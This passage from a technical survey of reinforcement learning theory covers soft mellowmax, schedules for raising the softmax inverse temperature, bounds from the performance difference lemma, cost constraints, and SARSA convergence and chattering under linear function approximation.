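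S = (1/ω) log Σ wᵢ exp(ωxᵢ), where wᵢ = exp(αxᵢ)/Σ exp(αxⱼ).

When α = 0, soft mellowmax is ordinary mellowmax, which always converges. When α is positive, it approaches the Boltzmann backup with β = α as ω shrinks to zero, and that backup may not converge.

Soft mellowmax approximates the maximum more closely than mellowmax does. Gan and colleagues prove that, for α at least as large as ω, it falls short of the maximum by at most (1/ω) log((n+1)/2), where n is the number of actions. With ten actions, this bound is 1.70/ω, compared with 2.30/ω for mellowmax. The shortfall also disappears when one action's value is far above the others, as it does for the Boltzmann backup.

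The convergence guarantee, however, nearly disappears. For positive α, Gan and colleagues prove a contraction only when

α ≤ ω/(exp(cω) − 1), with c = 2R/(1−γ),

where R is the largest absolute reward. If γ = 0.99 and R = 1, then c is 200, and at ω = 1 the condition requires α to be below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷. In their single-agent game experiments they chose α and ω from values of 1 and above. With the discount factor of 0.99 that they report, the theorem would cover those settings only if no reward exceeded about 0.0035.

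Gan and colleagues themselves give an example in which the property fails. At α = ω = 1, changing the values (50, 1) to (5, 1) changes soft mellowmax by 45.018, slightly more than the largest change in any value. A small excess can be enough to create several fixed points when γ is close to 1. If the reward for staying in the one-state example is 0.18 instead of 0.2, soft mellowmax with α = ω = 1 has fixed points at 0.44, 1.14 and 18. The highest is the optimal value, and an iteration that starts from zero ends at the lowest.

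### Letting β rise

Pan and colleagues keep the Boltzmann backup but increase β each round. With a fixed β, a proof can guarantee only limited accuracy. *A Smooth Polynomial Lyapunov Certificate for Convergence of Q-Learning* (2024) shows that Q-learning estimates with the Boltzmann backup approach a bounded neighbourhood of the optimal values. The paper uses a contraction argument for the maximum, log-sum-exp and mellowmax, but this argument does not apply to the Boltzmann backup.

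Pan and colleagues prove that value iteration converges to the optimal values if β tends to infinity. Let eₜ be the largest error in the state values after round t, and βₜ the inverse temperature in that round. The reasoning behind their bound for a fixed β then gives

eₜ ≤ γeₜ₋₁ + (log n)/βₜ.

Applying this inequality repeatedly, back to the start, gives

eₜ ≤ γᵗe₀ + (log n) Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ/βₖ,

with the sum over rounds k from 1 to t. The first term vanishes as t grows. For the sum, pick any small number c. Since β tends to infinity, there is a round K after which 1/βₖ is always below c, and the later rounds together contribute less than c/(1−γ). The first K rounds contribute a fixed amount multiplied by γᵗ⁻ᴷ, which also vanishes. The sum therefore ends up below any positive number, and the error tends to zero.

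This proof relies on the contraction of the maximum and on the backup's distance from the maximum, so it works equally well for log-sum-exp and mellowmax with a rising parameter. It does not require the Boltzmann backup to be a non-expansion.

In the one-state example, an iteration that starts from V = 0 with β fixed at 1 converges to the low fixed point, 0.334. With βₜ = t, the values rise slowly at first, but the low fixed point disappears before they can settle there. By the seventh round the probability of staying exceeds 0.999, and the values then rise towards 20 as in ordinary value iteration.

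For schedules of the form βₜ = tᵖ, the error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/tᵖ, though the discount factor also limits how fast it can fall. Under Pan and colleagues' formula, bringing the error below 0.1 in the one-state example takes about 1,390 rounds for p = 1 and 665 for p = 2. Raising p further does not help, because the discount factor alone makes 665 rounds necessary.

The schedules were tested on a 10 × 10 grid in which the agent earns 1 for reaching an apple, with γ = 0.9. Every fixed β left some error, though larger values left less. The schedules βₜ = t² and βₜ = t³ gave the smallest errors. Value iteration with βₜ = t² was about as fast as with the maximum.

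Increasing β quickly is less useful when the agent has to learn from experience. Pan and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a rising β also converges to the optimum, but if β rises too quickly, the backup acts like the maximum while the estimates are still poor. On the same grid, Q-learning agents reached the apple in the fewest steps with βₜ = t². The schedule βₜ = t did worse than ordinary Q-learning, and schedules with higher powers of t behaved increasingly like ordinary Q-learning.

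Geist and colleagues analyse another way to reach the original optimum, which penalises each new policy's distance from the previous round's policy rather than from a fixed distribution. With a KL penalty of strength 1/β, each new policy is proportional to the old one times exp(βQ). If the first policy is uniform, the policy after k rounds is a softmax of the sum of the k action-value tables computed so far. Its effective inverse temperature therefore grows like kβ, even though the penalty strength stays the same. If the calculations are exact, the average loss over the first K rounds falls at least as fast as 1/K.

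Both methods recover the optimal values by giving up a fixed limit on the policy's sensitivity to errors. If the agent also uses the rising β to choose actions, an error of size ε can move its action probabilities by up to tanh(βₜε/2), which approaches 1 as βₜ grows. Under the penalty on policy changes, an error of ε that recurs in every round can move the probabilities by up to tanh(kβε/2), although errors that vary in sign partly cancel when summed.

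## Proofs of what a bounded policy change implies for behaviour and returns

Each action an agent takes affects which states it meets next, so a small change in the policy at every state can add up to a large change in behaviour over many decisions. Below, π and π′ are the softmax policies for two tables of action values that differ by at most ε in every state. Within one state, the policies differ by at most tanh(βε/2) in total variation and at most β²ε²/2 in KL divergence.

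### Behaviour over many steps

The simplest bound adds up the changes. Suppose that two agents, one following π and the other π′, start in the same state and coordinate their random choices so that they take the same action as often as possible. As long as they have not yet separated, they choose different actions with probability at most tanh(βε/2) at each step. The probability that they separate within H steps is at most

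H · tanh(βε/2),

which also bounds the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over whole runs. With β = 1, ε = 0.01 and H = 1000, this gives about 5, which is uninformative. Multiplying the probabilities of staying together instead of adding those of separating gives 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.993, which is hardly better.

KL divergence gives a much smaller bound. The probability of a run is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio, and the log ratio for the run is the sum of the log ratios for its actions. Its expected value is therefore the sum of the expected KL divergences at the states visited, which is at most Hβ²ε²/2. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance to

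βε√H/2.

In the same example this is 0.16. The first bound reaches 1, and so loses all content, after 200 steps. The second takes 40,000.

The square root appears because the randomness in the agent's choices makes a small policy change hard to detect. Suppose the agent stays in one state with action values (1.00, 1.01), and an error swaps the two values. At β = 1, the expected number of times the agent picks the first action in 1,000 steps rises from 497.5 to 502.5. The standard deviation is about 16, so an observer who sees one run can barely tell which policy produced it. The total variation distance between the two distributions over runs is about 0.13, close to the bound of 0.16.

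A similar argument covers rare events. *Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating* (2020) recommends basing bounds for repeated use of the exponential mechanism on the narrow range of its log ratios. *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* combines the largest possible KL divergence per choice with a limit on how far the sum of log ratios can stray from its mean. This method allows each choice to depend on earlier ones, as an agent's choices do.

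In the example with β = 1, ε = 0.01 and H = 1000, the log ratio for a run has a mean of at most 0.05, and each step's contribution lies in an interval of length 0.02. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the log ratio exceeds 1.23 with probability at most 0.001. An event with probability 0.001 under π therefore has probability at most 3.4 × 0.001 + 0.001, or about 0.0044, under π′, compared with a limit of 0.16 from the total variation bound alone.

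Imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions, involves the same choice between adding up errors at each step and comparing whole runs. The standard analysis multiplies the error per step by the number of steps and by the range of the total reward. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, compare the distributions over whole runs instead, which removes the explicit factor for the number of steps. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap between the imitator's reward and the expert's did not grow with the length of the run once they normalised the rewards.

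### The performance difference lemma

To find the effect on returns, let J(π) be the expected discounted return of π from the start of a run. The state value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s, and Q^π(s,a) is the action value under π. Their difference,

A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s),

is the advantage of action a, which measures how much better it is to take a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. The average advantage under π itself is zero.

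Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the difference in return between any two policies is

J(π′) − J(π) = (1/(1−γ)) · E[A^π(s,a)],

where π′ chooses both the states and the actions. More precisely, s follows the discounted visit distribution d′, which gives state s the weight (1−γ) Σ γᵗP(sₜ = s), and a follows π′ in that state. (Kakade and Langford scale all values by 1−γ, which leaves the form of the equation unchanged.)

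The proof follows one run of π′, with states s₀, s₁, … and rewards r₀, r₁, …, and considers the sum

Σ γᵗ(rₜ + γV^π(sₜ₊₁) − V^π(sₜ)).

Each state value after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. This leaves the discounted return of the run minus V^π(s₀), which has expected value J(π′) − J(π). Given the state and action at step t, the term in brackets has expected value A^π(sₜ,aₜ), so averaging over runs of π′ gives the lemma.

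The lemma reduces a comparison over a whole run to a weighted average over single decisions. It doesn't require the policies to be similar or to be softmax policies.

### How far the return can change

In any one state, the average advantage of π′ equals

Σ (π′(a|s) − π(a|s)) · Q^π(s,a),

because subtracting V^π(s) from every action value changes nothing when the probability differences sum to zero. Going from π to π′ moves a total probability of at most tanh(βε/2) from some actions to others, and each unit of probability changes the value by at most the span of Q^π in that state. The lemma then gives

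|J(π′) − J(π)| ≤ span(Q) · tanh(βε/2)/(1−γ),

where span(Q) is the largest span in any state. Exchanging the roles of the policies shows that Q can be the action-value function of either one.

This Q is the actual expected return of a policy, which may differ from both of the tables that produced the policies.

The bound can hold with equality. Suppose an agent stays in one state with rewards of 0 and 0.1 for its two actions. The gap between their action values is 0.1 under every policy, and an error of 0.1 swaps them, as in the running example. With β = 10 and γ = 0.9, the return falls from 0.73 to 0.27. The difference equals the bound, 0.1 · tanh(0.5)/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.46.

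Often the span is unknown. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the only general limit on it is 1/(1−γ), which puts a second factor of 1/(1−γ) into the bound. The KL argument then does better. The expected reward at step t depends on t + 1 choices, counting from t = 0, so it changes by at most βε√(t+1)/2. Summing these changes with their discounts limits the change in return to

βε/(2(1−γ)^1.5).

The table compares these bounds for β = 1, ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, so returns lie between 0 and 100.

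| Bound | Largest change in return |
|---|---|
| Performance difference lemma, span of 1 | 0.5 |
| Performance difference lemma, span of 100 | 50 |
| KL divergence over the run, any span | 5 |

In the first row, the agent can quickly make up for a poor choice, while in the second, one choice can decide the entire return. With γ = 0.99, the lemma gives the smaller bound whenever the span is below about 10.

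### How often the agent visits each state

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, bound the change in where the agent spends its time. Let d and d′ be the discounted visit distributions of π and π′. A step of the process turns d into a distribution over next states, so

d = (1−γ)μ + γP_πd,

where μ is the distribution of the starting state and P_π is the transition matrix under π. Subtracting this from the same equation for π′ gives

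d′ − d = γP_π′(d′ − d) + γ(P_π′ − P_π)d.

A transition matrix never increases the sum of absolute entries, so the first term on the right is at most γ times as large as the left side. The second term is at most 2γ times the average total variation distance between the policies, weighted by d. Solving for the left side and halving it gives

total variation between d′ and d ≤ (γ/(1−γ)) · average policy change.

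For the softmax policies above, with βε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 0.495.

Their lemma has to cover every pair of policies, including pairs where one takes an action the other never takes. If π always stays put and π′ leaves forever with probability 0.005 at each step, their visit distributions differ by 0.33. Softmax policies can't differ in this way, because a value error multiplies each action probability by a limited factor. For them, applying the KL bound to the first t choices and averaging over t limits the difference in visit distributions to (βε/2)√(γ/(1−γ)), which is 0.05 with the same numbers.

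Achiam and colleagues use their lemma to prove that if they limit the average KL divergence between successive policies to c, the return can fall by at most √(2c) · γA/(1−γ)² per update. Here A is the largest absolute value, across states, of the new policy's average advantage. Their experiments use γ = 0.995, for which 1/(1−γ)² is 40,000. They acknowledge that the steps their theory guarantees are too small in practice, so their algorithm takes larger ones.

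### The loss from acting greedily on estimates

These bounds might suggest that a greedy policy, which can reverse its choice after a tiny error, must be fragile. But Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that acting greedily on estimates within ε of the optimal action values loses at most

2ε/(1−γ)

of the optimal return. (If the estimates are state values and the agent knows the rewards and transitions, the bound is 2γε/(1−γ).)

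The performance difference lemma gives a short proof. Suppose action a is best in some state but the greedy policy picks b. The estimate for b must be at least as high as the estimate for a. Each estimate is within ε of the true value, so b is truly at most 2ε worse than a. The greedy policy therefore loses at most 2ε per decision relative to the optimal action values, and by the lemma its total discounted loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ).

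An error can reverse the greedy choice only when the actions are nearly equal in value, and then the reversal lowers the return only slightly. In the one-state example with rewards of 0 and 0.1, the swapped estimates make the greedy agent take the wrong action every time. It loses 0.1 per step, or 1.0 in total at γ = 0.9, which is half the bound of 2.0.

A small loss in discounted return can still mean failure at a task, as Singh and Yee point out. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 100 steps away. With γ = 0.9, that reward is worth about 0.00003 at the start, so an agent that never reaches the goal loses almost nothing in discounted return.

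### What softmax adds to the loss

Under softmax, the expected estimate of the chosen action is at most (log n)/β below the highest estimate. Replacing estimates by optimal values costs at most another 2ε, so the loss in return is at most

(2ε + (log n)/β)/(1−γ).

This guarantee is weaker than the one for the greedy policy by up to (log n)/(β(1−γ)). But the two parts of the softmax loss cannot both reach their maximum in the same state, so the actual worst-case loss is smaller than the guarantee allows and can even be smaller than the greedy policy's.

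When the true values of two actions differ by g, the most harmful errors shrink the estimated gap to g − 2ε. The softmax policy then loses g/(1 + exp(β(g − 2ε))) on average. The table gives the largest such loss over all values of g for ε = 0.1.

| Rule | Largest policy change | Upper bound on loss per decision | Exact worst loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
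| Softmax, β = 10 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Softmax, β = 100 | 0.9999 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

(The upper bounds for softmax use the two-action shortfall of 0.278/β in place of (log n)/β.)

The best setting is β = 1/ε, which halves the greedy policy's worst loss. No rule can guarantee a smaller loss, because when two estimates tie, either action might be better by 2ε, and any rule gives one of them a probability of at most 1/2. For n actions, the smallest possible worst loss is 2ε(1 − 1/n), which softmax reaches at β = n/(2ε). Its advantage over greedy therefore shrinks as the number of actions grows.

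This advantage requires little smoothness. At β = 10, the errors can still move the policy by 0.46. Reducing that to 0.05 requires β = 1, where softmax's worst loss is well above the greedy policy's. A designer who cares only about the estimated reward has no reason to make the policy that smooth.

### Costs that the action values leave out

The guarantee for the greedy policy covers only the reward that the action values estimate. Actions with nearly equal values can differ greatly in other ways, such as energy use or damage to equipment.

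Suppose an agent stays in one state where both actions give a reward of 1, but the second also incurs a cost of 1, counted separately from the reward. With γ = 0.9, the return is 10 whatever the agent does. A greedy agent incurs a total discounted cost of either 0 or 10, and an error of one millionth in the estimated rewards can determine which.

A softmax agent with exact values picks each action half the time and incurs a cost of 5. At β = 10, an error of 0.01 in each value can raise the second action's probability to 0.55 and the cost to 5.5. The performance difference lemma holds for costs as well as rewards, so the change in any cost is at most

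span(Q_C) · tanh(βε/2)/(1−γ),

where Q_C is the expected discounted cost of each action under one of the two policies.

Continuity makes the total cost predictable, but it doesn't ensure that the cost is low. If the limit on the total cost is 6, the softmax agent stays within it despite the error, while the greedy agent may not. If the limit is 4, the softmax agent exceeds it even with exact values.

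A designer who can measure the cost can include it in the action values. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises its return while keeping one or more expected costs below set limits. A common method subtracts a multiple λ of the cost from the reward and adjusts λ until the policy meets the limit.

However, subtracting the cost does not remove ties and can create them. Suppose the first action now gives a reward of 1 at a cost of 1, the second gives a reward of 0.8 at no cost, and the limit on the total cost is 5. The best policy takes each action half the time, for a return of 9. With λ below 0.2, the greedy agent always takes the first action and incurs a total cost of 10. With λ above 0.2, it always takes the second and gives up reward unnecessarily. At exactly 0.2 the actions tie, and the greedy rule does not determine how often to take each.

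*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows the practical effect in a one-state problem with two actions. A standard method that updates the policy and λ together keeps oscillating. Guarantees for such methods typically apply to a policy chosen at random from all those produced during training, so the policy the agent uses may violate the limit. Lu and colleagues add an entropy bonus, which makes the best policy for each λ unique, and their method converges in the same problem.

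With a softmax policy, the cost varies smoothly with λ. At β = 10, the first action in the example has probability 1/(1 + exp(−10(0.2 − λ))). Setting λ to 0.2 gives the required probability of one half, and a λ of about 0.285 would meet a limit of 3. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) proves a more general smoothness result for the function that the method minimises to find λ. The proof assumes a condition on how often policies visit each state, but the analysis by Lu and colleagues needs no such coverage assumption.

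Softmax still loses some return, because it also randomises in states where the cost is irrelevant. With two actions, β = 10 and γ = 0.9, it can reduce return by as much as 0.28 even with exact action values. That loss may be acceptable where a small error could otherwise break a limit, but it brings no benefit if near-tied actions have the same costs.

### Errors that are small only on average

All these guarantees assume that the value error is at most ε in every state. Checking this directly requires the optimal values, but Singh and Yee describe an indirect test. If one round of value iteration changes no entry in the value table by more than c, the table is within c/(1−γ) of the optimal values, because later rounds change it by at most γc, γ²c and so on. With γ = 0.99, a largest change of 0.001 guarantees a value error of at most 0.1 and a greedy loss of at most 20. The test must cover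 every state, but designers usually measure errors only in states that the agent has visited.

The average error on such data can be low even when the loss is large. Suppose an agent can go left and receive 1, or go right to a second state where it chooses between rewards of 10 and 0. The training data come from a policy that goes right once in 1,000 runs. The estimates are exact except that they swap the two rewards in the second state, so each is off by 10. The average error over the decisions in the data is only about 0.01.

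With γ = 0.9, going right has an estimated value of 9, which is also its optimal value. The greedy agent therefore goes right, takes the wrong action and receives 0, a loss of 9. Using the average error of 0.01 in the greedy bound would wrongly give a loss of at most 0.2. A softmax policy with β = 1 also goes right and then takes the wrong action almost every time.

Let ε(s) be the largest error in state s. The proof of the greedy bound shows that the greedy policy loses at most 2ε(s) in that state, so its total loss is at most 2/(1−γ) times the average of ε(s) over the states the greedy policy visits. The average in the example does not give a valid bound because the data came from another policy, which hardly ever visited the second state.

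Kakade and Langford measure this mismatch by a ratio. Suppose that the average advantage of the best action, over the states that π visits, is at most c. Then π is within

(c/(1−γ)) · max d⋆(s)/d(s)

of the optimal return, where d⋆ is the visit distribution of an optimal policy. If an optimal policy visits some state 1,000 times as often as π does, this factor is at least 1,000. To keep it from becoming arbitrarily large, Kakade and Langford start training runs from a wide range of states.

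For a comparison between two softmax policies, an average error can be enough. The performance difference lemma allows the average to run over the states that either policy visits, and tanh is concave for positive inputs, so the change in return is at most

span(Q) · tanh(βε̄/2)/(1−γ),

where ε̄ is the average of ε(s) over one policy's visits and Q is the action-value function of the other policy. The greedy rule has no such guarantee. It may avoid a state because of a tiny difference in value and then, after a tiny error, go there every time and meet estimates that nobody has checked. A softmax policy with a moderate β would already have visited that state often, and any large errors there would have raised the average.

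But ε(s) includes the errors of actions that the agent rarely takes. Suppose the agent takes one of two actions with probability 0.001 and overestimates its value by 2, while its estimate for the other action is exact. The average error, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, is 0.002. The overestimate raises the first action's probability to 0.007 at β = 1 and to nearly 1 at β = 10. At β = 10, that action's true value is 0.69 lower than the other's, so the agent loses about 0.69 at every such decision.

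Kakade and Langford also limit policy changes without relying on accurate values. Their updated policy follows the old policy with probability 1 − α and a proposed new one with probability α, so no state's action probabilities move by more than α in total variation, however large the value errors are. For a small enough α, the return improves whenever the proposed policy's advantage, averaged over the states that the old policy visits, is positive, even if the proposed policy chooses badly in some states.

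## Learning loops in which the policy shapes its own value estimates

The bounds so far compare the policies that follow from two fixed sets of action values, but a learning agent's values change as it learns. Its current estimates set its action probabilities, which affect the states it visits and the data it collects. The probabilities also affect which action values are correct, because Q(s,a) depends on what the agent will do after taking action a. An error in the current estimates can therefore change the policy and lead to a different error in the next estimates.

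Asadi and Littman's SARSA run, whose estimates never settled, was a loop of this kind that kept its values in a small table. Larger problems require approximating the values, which gives the loop more ways to fail.

### A condition on β when evaluation is exact

In the simplest loop, the agent computes the exact action values of its current policy, then switches to the softmax policy for those values. If these two steps together are a contraction, repeating them converges to the same policy from every starting point.

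Suppose two policies differ by at most τ in total variation in every state, and let D be the largest span that any policy's action values can have in one state. By the performance difference lemma, applied from each state in turn, the two policies' state values differ by at most Dτ/(1−γ). An action value is a reward plus γ times an average of state values, so the action values differ by at most γDτ/(1−γ). The next two softmax policies then differ by at most β/2 times this amount. The loop is therefore a contraction if

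βγD/(2(1−γ)) < 1.

If all rewards lie between 0 and R, then D is at most R/(1−γ), and it is enough that

β < 2(1−γ)²/(γR).

For γ = 0.99 and R = 1, this requires β to be below 0.0002, so the agent acts almost at random. The first condition is the same as βD < 2(1−γ)/γ, and the right-hand side is about 0.02 at γ = 0.99. Since one action can be at most exp(βD) times as likely as another, any action is at most about 2% more likely than any other, whatever the scale of the rewards. At γ = 0.9 the limit is about 25%.

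The condition is sufficient but not necessary for convergence. In the one-state example from earlier, staying gives a reward of 0.2, leaving ends the process, and γ is 0.99. The condition requires β below about 0.001, although the fixed point is unique for every β up to 0.37. The difference comes from policies that the loop never returns to. Near the policy that always stays, a small change in the probability of staying changes the next policy by 495β times as much, so the loop is not a contraction there once β exceeds about 0.002. But at β = 0.1, no softmax policy in this example stays with probability above 0.88, because the value of staying never exceeds 20. The factor is at most 0.30 for all policies up to that limit, so the loop contracts from the second round on.

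For β between about 0.37 and 1.44, this example has the three fixed points described earlier, and the starting policy determines where the loop ends.

A unique fixed point can also be poor. At β = 0.001, the agent in this example stays about half the time and collects 0.198, although it could collect 20.

A greedy agent would do better here. Staying has a positive value under every policy, so the greedy agent finds the best policy after one round. More generally, Perkins and Precup recall in *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration* that greedy policy iteration with exact values never makes a policy worse and always stops at an optimal one. Jumps in the policy do no harm in that loop, but they become harmful when the agent can't represent its values exactly.

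### How approximation makes a greedy policy alternate

Large problems have too many states for a table of action values. A common alternative, linear function approximation, describes each state-action pair by a list of numbers called features and estimates its action value as a weighted sum of them. The algorithm learns only the weights. Pairs that share features also share weights, so the estimate for one pair depends on how often the agent meets the others.

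In one example, an agent moves between a left room and a right room but cannot tell which one it is in. The action "left" takes it to the left room and "right" takes it to the right room. It earns a reward of 1 when it changes rooms and 0 otherwise. It has one weight for each action, used in both rooms.

If a greedy agent always chooses "right", it stays in the right room and gets no reward. Through occasional exploration, it learns that "left" gives a reward of 1 there, so it switches to "left". It then stays in the left room, where "right" gives a reward of 1, and it switches back. If the agent evaluates each policy fully before changing it, it will keep switching forever.

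Now let p be the probability of "right" under a softmax policy. In the long run the agent is in the right room a fraction p of the time, so "right" pays 1 − p on average and "left" pays p. Both actions have the same expected future value, because the agent's later choices don't depend on the room. The gap between the two estimates is therefore 1 − 2p, and the next policy chooses "right" with probability

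1/(1 + exp(−β(1 − 2p))).

For every β, the only fixed point is p = 1/2. But one round multiplies a small deviation from it by −β/2, so the loop converges only when β is at most 2. When β is larger, the softmax agent also ends up alternating between two policies.

| β | Probability of "right" in the long run | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | alternates between 0.93 and 0.07 | 0.13 |
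| 4 | alternates between 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 10 | alternates between 0.99995 and 0.00005 | 0.0001 |

The alternation earns less than choosing at random, which earns 0.5 per step. It arises because each new policy overcorrects for the last. If the agent changes its estimates in small steps and adjusts its policy after each one, the averaged updates return p to 1/2 from nearby values for any finite β.

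### Chattering in SARSA

Standard SARSA can fail to settle even though it takes small steps. In a 1996 Carnegie Mellon University report, Geoffrey Gordon gave an example in which the weights keep moving within a bounded region. He called this behaviour chattering.

In Gordon's example, each episode begins with a choice between two actions. One leads to a state with cost 2 and the other to a state with cost 1, and then the episode ends. Each first action has its own weight, but the later states share a single weight w. SARSA moves the estimate for each first action towards w, so in the long run the estimates cannot reflect which route has the lower cost.

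If the agent takes the route with the lower return with probability p, w moves towards −(1 + p). Under a softmax policy, the average update is zero only when the two actions have equal estimated values, so p = 1/2 and all three weights equal −1.5.

Random fluctuations can start a long excursion from this point. Suppose w is slightly above both action estimates. Both estimates then rise, and the estimate for the action the agent takes more often rises faster because it gets more updates. If the better route's estimate is slightly ahead, its lead grows, the agent takes that route more often, and w rises further. With 10% random exploration, a greedy agent takes that route 95% of the time and w approaches −1.05. The other route's estimate catches up slowly. Once the two estimates tie again, the agent takes the worse route more often, w falls, and both estimates fall with it until the next excursion.

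A softmax policy has a threshold for this growth. Let d be the gap between the two action estimates and e the amount by which w exceeds their average. If the agent explores at random with probability η and otherwise follows a softmax policy, the gap changes on average at a rate proportional to

(1 − η)(βd/2)e − d/2

when d is small. It grows only if e exceeds 1/((1 − η)β). At β = 100 and η = 0.1, this threshold is 0.011. For a greedy policy with random exploration, the threshold is zero.

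Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2023), in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, ran Gordon's example with these settings and a constant step size of 0.01, and found that the estimates chattered. The chattering disappeared when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1. When they multiplied the rewards by 4 instead, the weights chattered but did not diverge.

Smaller rewards have an effect because they shrink the fluctuations in w relative to the threshold. With a step size of 0.01, the random order of the two costs makes w fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.035, three times the threshold. Multiplying the rewards by 0.1 reduces the standard deviation to 0.0035, well below the threshold. Lowering β from 100 to 10 would have the same effect.

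According to Zhang and colleagues, Gordon found that a shrinking step size slows chattering but never stops it. But Guin and Bhatnagar (2025), who also used β = 100 but let the step size shrink, report in *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* that the chattering stopped after a while. Their plots average five runs, which can hide chattering because the peaks of one run may cancel the troughs of another. Zhang and colleagues showed single runs for that reason.

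The two findings are compatible. Gordon tested a greedy policy with random exploration, for which any fluctuation is large enough to start an excursion. Under a softmax policy, the fluctuations eventually become too small to start one as the steps shrink.

Guin and Bhatnagar's own algorithm did not chatter on this problem. It is an actor-critic method, which stores the policy in separate parameters and changes them more slowly than the value estimates, so the estimates have time to adjust to each policy.

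Gordon proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that chattering is bounded for SARSA and for V(0), the method behind the backgammon program TD-Gammon, so their weights cannot diverge. His SARSA agent keeps its policy fixed during each episode. A finite problem has only finitely many greedy policies with a given rate of exploration, so the weights move among the value estimates of those policies.

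### From existence to convergence

A continuous policy guarantees that a fixed point exists. De Farias and Van Roy proved this in 2000 for linear approximation with a softmax policy, according to *Convergence of SARSA with linear function approximation* (Palmborg, 2023). The idea is that evaluating any policy returns weights of limited size. If the policy varies continuously with the weights, the map from old weights to new ones is continuous and sends a large enough ball into itself. The map therefore leaves some point of the ball unchanged, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. With a greedy policy, the map has jumps and there may be no such point.

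This theorem does not guarantee that the fixed point is unique or that an algorithm will reach it. In the two-room example, the fixed point exists for every β, but the loop with full evaluation does not reach it when β is above 2.

Perkins and Precup proved convergence in 2002 for policies that change slowly enough as the action values change. Their agent runs SARSA under a fixed policy until the weights converge, computes a new policy from the resulting values, and repeats. They assume that the features are linearly independent, that every action keeps at least some minimum probability, and that under any policy the agent keeps reaching every state without following a fixed cycle. Under these assumptions, the loop converges to the same policy from any starting point if the policy's Lipschitz constant is below some positive threshold.

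The proof traces how a change in the policy passes through the loop. The change alters the transition probabilities between state-action pairs, which alter how often the agent visits each pair. The visit frequencies determine the linear equations that the weights solve. At each stage the change grows by at most a fixed factor, so a small enough Lipschitz constant in the last stage, from values back to policy, makes the whole loop a contraction. The argument is the same as for exact evaluation, except that with approximation the policy also affects its own values through the visit frequencies.

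The theorem doesn't give the required constant, which depends on rewards and transition probabilities that the agent usually doesn't know. Perkins and Precup suggest starting with a responsive policy and reducing its Lipschitz constant whenever the policies don't get closer together. They also report constructing an example in which the loop fails to converge when the constant is too large.

Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, extended the result to standard SARSA, which changes its policy after every step. They prove that, with a finite number of states and suitably shrinking step sizes, the weights converge with probability 1 if the policy's Lipschitz constant is small enough. If the policy were fixed, the averaged updates would reduce the distance to the fixed point at some rate c. Changes in the policy can increase that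 distance at a rate of at most λ, which is proportional to the Lipschitz constant, so the weights converge if λ is below c.

A later version of the paper corrects this proof. In the corrected proof, λ is also proportional to the size of the rewards, so small rewards can make up for a large Lipschitz constant. A result about softmax policies should have this property, because these policies depend on β and the rewards only through their product. In a comparison, Zhang and colleagues write that Melo and colleagues' analysis needs a small Lipschitz constant however small the rewards are, but this does not apply to the corrected proof.

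These theorems assume a process that never ends, but Gordon's example ends, as do many games and navigation tasks. Palmborg proves convergence for such episodic problems with an algorithm that updates its weights and policy once per episode. The proof again requires a small enough Lipschitz constant, and it requires that every policy eventually reach the end of an episode.

### Rates, and what remains when the constant is large

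*Finite-Sample Analysis for SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (Zou, Xu and Liang, 2019) shows how fast SARSA converges. After T steps, the expected squared distance between the weights and their limit is at most of order (log T)³/T. To control the size of the updates, the algorithm pulls the weights back whenever they leave a ball of a chosen radius. The same order holds if the agent makes any fixed number of updates between policy changes, so it doesn't have to wait for each evaluation to converge.

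The proof is difficult because the data come from a policy that keeps changing. Zou and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary one that froze its policy a short time ago. The frozen agent soon visits states with stable frequencies, which makes its average update easy to calculate. The real agent can't have moved far from it in that time, because its learning steps are small and its policy is Lipschitz.

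Their condition on the Lipschitz constant is explicit but very strict. Suppose there are two actions, rewards of at most 1 and a ball of radius 100, and the agent's distance from its long-run state frequencies falls by 10% per step. Even in the most favourable case, the condition then allows a change of size 1 in the weights to move an action's probability by at most about 0.0004.

Zhang and colleagues' main theorem requires the product of the Lipschitz constant and the largest reward to be small. It therefore allows a large constant only if the rewards are small enough, although the abstract describes an analysis for arbitrary Lipschitz constants. Unlike Zou and colleagues' condition, this one doesn't become stricter as the ball grows. But Zhang and colleagues prove only that the weights approach a region around a fixed point, and that region grows with the ball. They acknowledge that the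 region can be very large and that the theorem doesn't describe how well the resulting policies perform. They also give the Lipschitz constant of softmax as β instead of the β/2 that Nair proved, so the condition looks twice as strict as it needs to be.

No theorem here covers policies that respond strongly to rewards of ordinary size. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers usually tune their softmax policies to be fairly responsive, and that greedy policies with some random exploration, which are also common, have no finite Lipschitz constant. An agent that stores its values in a table can gradually become greedy and still reach the optimum if it keeps trying every action. Melo and colleagues observe that with linear approximation, raising β over time eventually violates the condition that the convergence proofs rely on.

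### Q-learning with a policy that ignores the scale of the weights

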